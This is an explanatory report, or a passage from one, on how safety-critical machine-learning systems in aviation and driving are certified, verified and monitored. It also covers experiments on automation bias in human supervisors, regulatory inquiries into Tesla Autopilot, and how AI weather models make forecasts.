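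The traditional process can fail for ordinary software too. Boeing equipped its 737 MAX with MCAS, a program that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set off MCAS repeatedly on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had not rated such a failure as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, and the FAA had accepted the design. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out reliance on a single sensor. Engineers had verified that the software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong, which validation should have revealed.

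### Approving a component that learned its behaviour

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing "learning assurance", an approach that moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. A developer defines the operating conditions, sets requirements for the data, and shows that the training and test examples represent those conditions. After training, the developer tests the network on separate data, then checks that the version running on the aircraft's computer behaves the same way. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that a network's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it.

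Pai also expects regulators to bring back numerical targets, requiring one for each learned component in addition to a level of rigour. His example is a system that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the pilots if they approach one. Losing the alert is a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking out, so the limit is one failure per 1,000 flight hours. After engineers divide that limit among the parts of the system and allow for an average of two signs per flight, the target for missed signs is 2 in 10,000.

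The camera supplies 12 images in the time available. Suppose the software confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least six of them. If misses in different images were independent, the network could miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the target. But 12 images taken in quick succession look much alike, and a network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same image. Glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in most of them. An error rate per image therefore means little unless engineers also measure how often errors occur together.

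None of EASA's new framework was binding by September 2026. The agency published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that comments had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. EASA had also issued a draft third edition of its guidance in June. The 2024 edition covers AI that assists people or acts under their oversight, but not more advanced automation, in which people have little or no chance to intervene.

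Companies also need an agreed method of showing that they comply, which ED-324 is meant to provide. It will be numbered ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explained why engineers could not reliably use the existing standards for AI. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) then set out the development process that was to be the core of the new standard.

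A draft of the standard went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, while the working group's web page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) had given a target of 31 December. Anyone seeking approval in early 2026 therefore had at best a draft to follow, seven years after the committee began.

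In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans but no method of approval. The agency intends to start with uses where a failure would do little harm. It treats components that stop learning before release separately from those that keep learning in service, because an inspector can at least examine a fixed version of the first kind.

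In the meantime, regulators can approve individual products by writing special conditions for unusual designs. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said that early in 2026 the agency might certify an AI system that detects air traffic. EASA's September paper does not mention such an approval, and it describes helping flight crews as a use that companies are exploring. The public record therefore contains no clear example of a certified learned component, and certainly none in a function whose failure could bring down an airliner.

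### A proof for a collision-avoidance network

In formal verification, engineers describe a set of inputs and calculate whether any of them could produce a forbidden output. This could give regulators a mathematical proof, which neither tests nor inspections provide. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

The designers of ACAS Xu scored five possible instructions in advance for a huge number of encounters and stored the scores in a table. The instructions are to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing because the aircraft is "clear of conflict". The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. The networks only approximate the table, which raised the question of whether they ever give dangerous instructions.

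*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, lists ten properties that networks of this kind should have. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict". Distances, speeds and angles vary continuously, so this property covers infinitely many encounters, and testing could never check them all.

Each network contains 300 units. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If one of these two cases is fixed for every unit, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. But 300 units with two cases each have about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

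A network with two units shows how a solver can avoid most of this work. The input x lies between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, the other does the same with −x, and the network adds the two outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so a rough calculation that adds the two maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the claim.

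The solver then splits the problem into cases. If x is positive, the unit that uses −x must output zero, so the total is x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or negative, the unit that uses x outputs zero and the total is −x, which is also at most 1. The proof needs two cases rather than four because the sign of x determines which case applies to both units.

Katz and colleagues' solver split on a unit only when it had to, but the work was still slow. Proving the property about oncoming aircraft took about eight hours for 42 networks. Another property took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on four more. A third took 50 hours for one network. The solver also found real violations, one of which took 11 hours. The researchers proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means the running time of every known method grows explosively with network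 size in the worst cases.

Solvers have improved greatly since then. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition for them, the best solvers settle questions about ACAS Xu within a limit of about two minutes each. Since 2022 the competition has also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million stored numbers, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. This difference in size exaggerates the progress, because the questions about VGG-16 concern very small changes to particular photographs, whereas a single ACAS Xu property can cover a large share of all possible encounters.

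### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the property someone wrote down. The ACAS Xu properties concern the network's output at one moment, but the system is meant to keep aircraft apart for a whole encounter. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, one aircraft that obeys instantly and another that flies straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. Proofs of sensible-looking properties had not ruled out these collisions, even though the networks, a research prototype, were the most thoroughly studied in the field.

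It is also unusually easy to write exact rules for ACAS Xu, because each of its inputs is a number with a physical meaning. But nobody can write an exact rule for which arrangements of pixels in a camera image show a runway or a car, so a solver has no such rule to check a network against.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues measure a vision system's errors, which avoids having to define what it should recognise. They record how often the system misjudges a position, express the results as ranges of probability, and calculate the highest chance of failure within those ranges. When the system moves to a new environment, they use data from there to estimate how likely it is that the ranges still apply. The result could be, for instance, 90% confidence that at least 99% of runs will be safe, with lower confidence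 if the new environment is very different.

This is less misleading than a guarantee that depends on the unstated assumption that nothing has changed. But it relies on a sample of past errors, so supporting a claim of one failure in a billion would again take an enormous amount of data. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and a simple simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, both far easier than landing an aircraft.

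Researchers who want a proof about images usually ask the narrower question of whether the output could change if every pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that the answer reveals little about real driving, because a range of pixel changes wide enough to include a night scene would also include images that no camera could produce.

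In September 2026 they proposed a way to prove limits on how far realistic changes in light and weather can shift a network's steering. They trained small networks to steer a car in a simulator, where they could produce the same view in clear weather and again in fog, at night or with a low sun. They then blended the clear and altered images in proportions set by a single number, from 0 for clear to 1 for the full effect, so the proof has to deal with only one unknown even though thousands of pixels change. At points along the route, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into 16 pieces and calculated limits on how far the steering could drift in each. From these they worked out the worst average drift along the road and compared it with the most the car could tolerate without leaving its lane.

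Before using blended images, the researchers tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, but it changed the network's steering far more than the simulator's own fog did. A proof based on the formula would have been mathematically correct but would not have applied to the simulator's fog.

On a simulated highway, the calculation agreed with test drives in all six cases involving fog, night or low sun. The researchers had used drives on the same highway to set a constant in the calculation, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. A second road with tighter bends was a fairer test because they kept the same constant, and there the calculation agreed with test drives in four of six cases. In the other two cases, fog and night, a network trained on all the conditions drove safely but the researchers could not certify it. Their calculation allows the fog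 to change in the worst possible way from one point on the road to the next, which never happens on a test drive.

Ghalan and colleagues also argue that the method can find failures between the conditions that engineers test. On the second road, a network trained only in clear weather had a calculated drift of 69% of the tolerable limit in full fog, but just over 100% with the dial at 0.41. A calculation for full fog alone would have passed the network. However, the car left its lane on every test drive in full fog, even though the calculated drift there was tolerable, so the result at 0.41 cannot explain those failures. Perhaps small errors carried the car to positions where it steered worse than the average suggested. The researchers plan to test the intermediate strengths, which would show whether the predicted failures occur.

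Even if they are, the proof covers one small task. The cars had a single camera, drove at a constant 20 mph and controlled only the steering. The largest network had about 102,000 units of the kind used in ACAS Xu, and the researchers kept the networks small because larger ones require more computation. They present the method as an addition to simulation, not a replacement.

### Covering the operating conditions

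EASA's guidance asks developers to show that their test data cover all the operating conditions. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note that the guidance does not settle how to show this. They tried to quantify the requirement using VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

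VerticalCAS has five inputs. The researchers divided the height difference between the aircraft into 30-foot steps, the time to their closest approach into one-second steps, and the other inputs similarly. This produced about 55 million combinations. They reduced these to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and ignoring the previous instruction, then to 76,416 by removing encounters they considered harmless.

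Some of these removals follow from physics. An aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute can cover about 530 feet in ten seconds. So if the closest approach is ten seconds away and the other aircraft is more than about 630 feet above or below, the two cannot come within 100 feet of each other, the limit for a near-collision.

Stefani and colleagues then examined 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%. A large number of tests can therefore leave most of the operating conditions untested. The low coverage doesn't show how well VerticalCAS works, because nobody had designed those simulations to cover every combination. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can use to create new tests.

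The removals are easier to criticise than the low score. The researchers left out encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, because these pose no immediate danger. But a faulty network might tell an aircraft that is safely climbing away to descend, and testers who skip these encounters would miss that error. The researchers also left out the other aircraft's vertical speed, and restoring it would multiply the number of combinations by 32.

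Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary but not sufficient. A combination counts as covered after one test, even if the network gave the wrong answer. The method also needs a short list of inputs with clear meanings. For a landing camera, it might cover visibility, sun angle and distance, but it could not cover every possible arrangement of pixels.

### Checking the network in use

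When engineers cannot prove in advance that a network is right, they can use a runtime monitor to catch its errors. This can make certification easier because the monitor can be ordinary software, which developers already know how to get approved. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

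*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a system that uses a camera to locate an aircraft during landing. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each image and estimates its uncertainty about each mark. A program then uses the runway's known dimensions to find the aircraft position and angle that best fit the marks. It calculates where the corners should appear from that position and angle, and rejects the image if the marks are too far from those points relative to the estimated uncertainty. Satellite-navigation receivers use the same kind of check to detect a faulty signal.

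The network's marks were off by less than a pixel on average. In one image, though, it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The monitor can flag this error because the runway would not look like that from any real position. When the researchers introduced the same error into their other test images, the monitor's scores for them were clearly separate from its scores for normal images.

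This check can miss errors because it has little spare information. Four corners give eight coordinates, and six are needed to work out the aircraft's position and orientation, which leaves only two for finding mistakes. If the network shifts all the corners together, they may perfectly fit a position that is possible but wrong. Valentin and colleagues say that their monitor gets worse as the errors at different corners become more alike, and that it cannot detect a fault when they match completely. This is a serious limit, because mistaking a parallel runway for the right one would move all four corners at once. The researchers tested only one large, artificial error, which isn't enough to establish a detection rate for landings, and they want further tests on real-world images.

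Other monitors examine the input and try to detect images unlike those used in training. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that an input can be unfamiliar even when the system is working within its approved operating conditions. A Chinese road sign is outside those conditions for a car designed for Europe, and the maker can avoid it by restricting where the car drives. A rare European sign is within the conditions, but the network may not have learned it from the few examples in its training images, so the monitor has to detect it.

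False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. Suppose it checks 30 images a second during a three-minute approach and wrongly rejects one normal image in 1,000. It will check 5,400 images and raise about five false alarms on each landing. Engineers can make it wait for several rejections in a row before raising an alarm, but then a real problem has longer to develop.

A monitor also needs a safe alternative to switch to. Early in an approach, a crew that loses the camera system can continue on other instruments or climb away and try again, and pilots train for both. A few seconds before touchdown, they have much less time to do either. If the alternative is a person, the safety argument again depends on someone noticing an alert and responding correctly, as Boeing assumed pilots would. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that developers must show the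 person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

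## Experiments on whether people catch the mistakes of automation

Several of the safety arguments described so far depend on a person stepping in when the machine is wrong. Psychologists doubted this arrangement long before machine learning reached cars or aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating the easy parts of a job makes the hard parts harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operator, including the rare emergencies.

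An operator in that position loses physical skill through lack of practice. Someone who used to bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments now overshoots and has to correct. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

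Watching for faults is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for choosing which decisions to reject. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, where operators rarely have to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

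Researchers distinguish three ways supervisors fail. Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention when someone watches for a rare event. It can happen without automation, as when a night guard watches an empty car park. Complacency means checking automation less because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. Even an alert planner can show this bias by approving a recommended route without looking at the weather.

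### Missed events and bad advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the results in more detail. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's job on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each.

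Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in an average of 3.92 of six cases (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

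Even so, the aid improved the overall score. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. According to the 1999 abstract, unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of the session as a whole. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid therefore helped overall if every mistake mattered equally, but did harm if a mistake on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on the others. That could easily be the case in safety work, because automation tends to fail in unusual situations.

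On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who saw the aid as relieving them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Warning people that software makes mistakes may therefore do little for those who have come to see checking as the software's job.

The experiment tested students who had ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake, so Aviation Today (2000) extrapolated a long way when it took the results as a warning about modern cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft in a simulator and also found both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful people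 may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there, so an organisation cannot rely on supervisors' own accounts of how well they check the automation.

Skitka's team then tested whether a second person helped, in an experiment where 48 of 144 students worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%, and working in pairs made no detectable difference. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to do, and each partner may have relied on the other. Unless someone measures what each reviewer catches, it isn't safe to assume that a chain of reviewers, including the one that SMART's recommendations pass through, catches more mistakes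 than a single reviewer would.

Air-traffic controllers show a similar pattern. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman reported simulator experiments in which experienced controllers used an aid that predicted when two aircraft would come too close. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lighter mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Such an aid can improve the average result while making the worst cases worse, so evaluating it requires knowing how often it fails and how bad those failures are.

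In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Few of these experiments resemble a cockpit or a control room, and they measure everyday performance more than rare disasters. But the results support Bainbridge's point that someone who is worse than the computer at a decision will struggle to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

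### When errors become rare

If a system makes errors at rate e and its supervisor misses a share m of them, errors get through at rate e × m. When engineers reduce e, supervisors see fewer errors and may check less carefully, which raises m. The table uses invented values of m to show how this could affect a tool that becomes ten times more accurate.

| | System's error rate (e) | Share the supervisor misses (m) | Errors that get through (e × m) |
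|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1 in 100 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| New system, supervisor as careful as before | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| New system, supervisor less careful | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| New system, supervisor approves everything | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the third row, a tenfold improvement in the software makes the combination of software and human checker only twice as safe. A planner who handles 50 recommendations a day would have seen an error every two working days with the old software and every 20 with the new one, so a decline in checking is plausible. In the last row, the safety gain disappears. But m can't go above 100%, so if engineers made this tool 20 times more accurate, fewer errors would get through than before even if nobody checked.

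Experiments are needed to measure how much m rises. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* on volunteers who looked for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one bag in 100 did. Tools became 50 times rarer, while missed tools fell from 3.5% of bags to 0.3%, a drop of about 12 times. In this experiment, at least, most of the benefit of rarer tools remained despite the rise in m. Later researchers disagreed about how much of that rise came from volunteers pressing a button too hastily.

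The formula also leaves out the errors a supervisor can add by rejecting good recommendations. These errors matter more as the system improves. If a tool errs once in 1,000 recommendations, and its supervisor misses half of those errors and makes a harmful change to one in 500 good recommendations, the combined error rate is about one in 400, which is worse than the tool's rate alone.

Few organisations can measure m, the rate at which their own staff miss the automation's errors, from ordinary work. If a planner receives 50 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, a manager would wait 600 working days for 30 errors, which would give only a rough estimate of m. The manager would also need another way to find the errors the planner missed.

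### Drivers who must take over

Driver assistance gives ordinary people a harder version of this job, with seconds to act. A Level 3 car at least prompts the driver to take over, so researchers can measure the response. A 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people in a driving simulator, on a motorway at about 70 mph. When the car prompted them to take over, with no emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, enough time for the car to travel between 60 and 800 metres. Response times were longer and varied more when drivers were busy with something else.

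Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. But takeover times mostly measure how long someone takes to steer, brake or switch the automation off, not how long they take to understand the problem. Bainbridge's operators needed a quarter of an hour or more to understand the state of a plant. A road is simpler, but a driver can still grab the wheel before working out what is wrong.

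A Level 2 system may give no takeover request, because the driver is supposed to be watching. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to record what drivers do while using such systems. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies. In one, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed on highways. With the system on, they ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often than when driving unaided, and they were distracted more than 30% of the time. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, but the third did not; it drove after Volvo had updated the steering and the attention reminders.

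The other study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. None had used such a system before. The car monitored attention by checking whether the driver turned the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't, it flashed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

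The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate at which reminders escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel. In the ten seconds before and after a reminder, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than they had at first.

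A manufacturer that counted only escalations would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive. But the warnings do change drivers' behavior, and Mueller and colleagues took this as a sign that better safeguards could teach better habits. The percentages are rough because the study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The study did not measure crashes, and IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to determine.

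### The Autopilot inquiry

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked on the road. Early in the investigation, it found that drivers could have seen these scenes for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, every driver had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision. Fortune (2022) reported that Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than a second before the crash, too late to help anyone who was not already watching.

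NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could examine the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks.

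The record shows that the checks failed to keep some drivers attentive, but it cannot provide a value for m. A driver who notices a stopped fire engine and brakes in time leaves no crash report, so the record contains only cases in which supervision failed. It also doesn't show whether Autopilot raises or lowers the overall crash rate, which NHTSA says is uncertain because Tesla does not learn of every crash. The company mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

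Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2,031,220 vehicles and strengthen the controls with a software update. By January 2026 it had updated almost 99% of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In April 2024, after 20 crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) describes a test in which the agency covered the camera that watches the driver and found that the update did not make warnings begin any sooner. Koopman, the safety engineer, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

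The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion in the two and a half years since. In March 2026 it also moved a separate investigation, into Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, to a later stage. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the system detects when glare, dust or something similar has blinded its cameras, and whether it alerts the driver. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. A supervising driver can't see what the cameras are missing, and so needs the car to warn them.

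In September 2026 a Democratic member of the House urged NHTSA to act on drivers who misuse both systems (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). On 13 October a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If it was, they will need to find out why the attention checks let a sleeping driver continue.

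### Remote staff

Remote staff for driverless taxis answer requests from the cars rather than watch for errors. This suits human attention better than watching does, because a question gives a person something to do, but staff aren't asked about errors the car doesn't detect.

With one person for every 43 cars, Waymo can give each car an average of at most 84 seconds of a person's time per hour. That may be enough on a normal day, when cars request help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Whether Waymo has enough people therefore depends on the number of requests per person at the busiest moment, which a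 fleet-wide average doesn't show.

Once connected, the person has to understand a scene they were not watching a moment earlier, as did the operators Bainbridge described. A stopped car can usually wait while they do this. But companies have released much less about the accuracy of the answers than about staff numbers and delays.

### What might help

A camera that follows the driver's eyes can monitor attention more strictly than Tesla's steering check, which a driver can satisfy with an occasional nudge of the wheel. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that many systems did not properly monitor whether the driver was looking at the road, or gave reminders that were too late or too weak. Even a good camera cannot detect what the driver is thinking about. General Motors' Super Cruise watches the driver's face, but 53% of its users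 told IIHS that they were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, according to Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022).

A design that keeps the driver involved may work better than one that only checks on the driver. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the competing systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers accustomed to systems that pause and resume were more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. Buyers choose their own cars, so some of this difference could come from the drivers rather than the systems.

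Training has a mixed record. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, students who learned only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Neither telling students that they must check nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction significantly reduced this number. Students who also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, about a third fewer. But no form of training reduced the number of events students missed when the aid failed to announce them, perhaps because a missing instruction gave them no prompt to check.

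An organisation can also plant failures. Airport security software inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans and afterwards shows screeners whether they spotted them. Screeners therefore see apparent weapons more often, and the organisation can measure m directly. If a planner's tool made one real error in 20 working days, one planted error a day would provide 20 times as much practice as the real errors.

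Bainbridge called it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the computer. She cited a study in which performance was worse with computer help, because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added work. Planted errors avoid some of these problems if people know that managers planted them and that the real tool is still as reliable as they believed. Planted errors also have to be harmless, like a false weapon on a screen. A bad route sent to a working control centre could hurt someone, so in aviation the safe place for most planted failures is a simulator. Simulator training can cover only failures that someone thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to practise general strategies for solving problems instead of memorising responses.

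Displaying a system's uncertainty could help supervisors see when to look more closely. In a simulator study that Helldin and colleagues published in 2013, 59 people rode in a self-driving car through snow. Those who could see the car's confidence level took over faster when necessary and also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away is sensible if the display is accurate, but it increases the harm when the display shows high confidence and the car is wrong. Developers therefore have to test the display as thoroughly as the system, and the display has the same difficulty as any detector of unfamiliar situations.

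Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Companies must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The Act applies to cars and aircraft mostly indirectly, by requiring regulators to take these duties into account when they write the rules for each industry.

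Skitka's results suggest that awareness helps people catch bad advice but does little to help them notice problems the system doesn't flag. Article 14 sets no share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could provide the information, the training and the stop button without measuring m. The article is stricter about biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The checks need to be separate because two people who rely on each other may catch no more errors than one.

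### Where supervision works

Bainbridge sorted failures by how quickly a person would have to respond. If stopping is simple and inexpensive, the machine should stop by itself. If a failure develops over several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and act. If it takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. She wrote that the process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By this standard, driver assistance at highway speed depends most on its supervisors when they have only seconds to respond, which is when they are least reliable. A planner who reviews a route an hour before departure has enough time to respond.

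People need something to compare the output with, as well as time to check it. Skitka's students with the automated aid had accurate gauges and mostly failed to use them, but the unaided students, who had to read the same gauges to do the job, missed almost nothing. People also notice more when their ordinary work includes frequent problems. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice in controlling the process and thinking about it, practice they would not get with a nearly perfect system.

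*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers usually see variation in human performance as a fault to remove, although training, procedures and automation would seldom work unless people adapted them to the situation. The experiments above mostly count failures that the researchers planted, so they record few of the problems that people prevent by adapting. This is a fair objection to the claim that human supervisors are useless, but it is a stronger argument for giving people an active part in the work than for asking them to watch. Weather forecasters have one of the better versions of the job, because they have hours to decide, a physics-based forecast for comparison and regular feedback on their earlier judgements.

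## How AI weather forecasts are scored, and where they fail

The regular feedback that helps weather forecasters judge their own work also lets them test new software. They can run a model on past or current weather data and compare its forecast with what happened. Researchers have tested AI weather models this way on a large scale, but they still disagree about how well the models predict the most dangerous weather.

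### How a learned model makes a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes. A supercomputer repeats this calculation until it reaches the forecast date. Most AI weather models contain no such equations. Developers train such a model on pairs of past weather maps, a few hours apart, adjusting its parameters until it can predict the second map in each pair from the first.

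One example is FourCastNet, from the chipmaker Nvidia. As Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), it takes in 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. It then starts again from that prediction, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps, and an early mistake affects every later step. Training one copy took about a week on four graphics processors. Once trained, models of this kind run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

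The training maps usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so ECMWF ran a physics-based model through past decades and kept correcting it to fit their observations. The result covers the globe in cells a quarter of a degree wide, or about 28 km at the equator.

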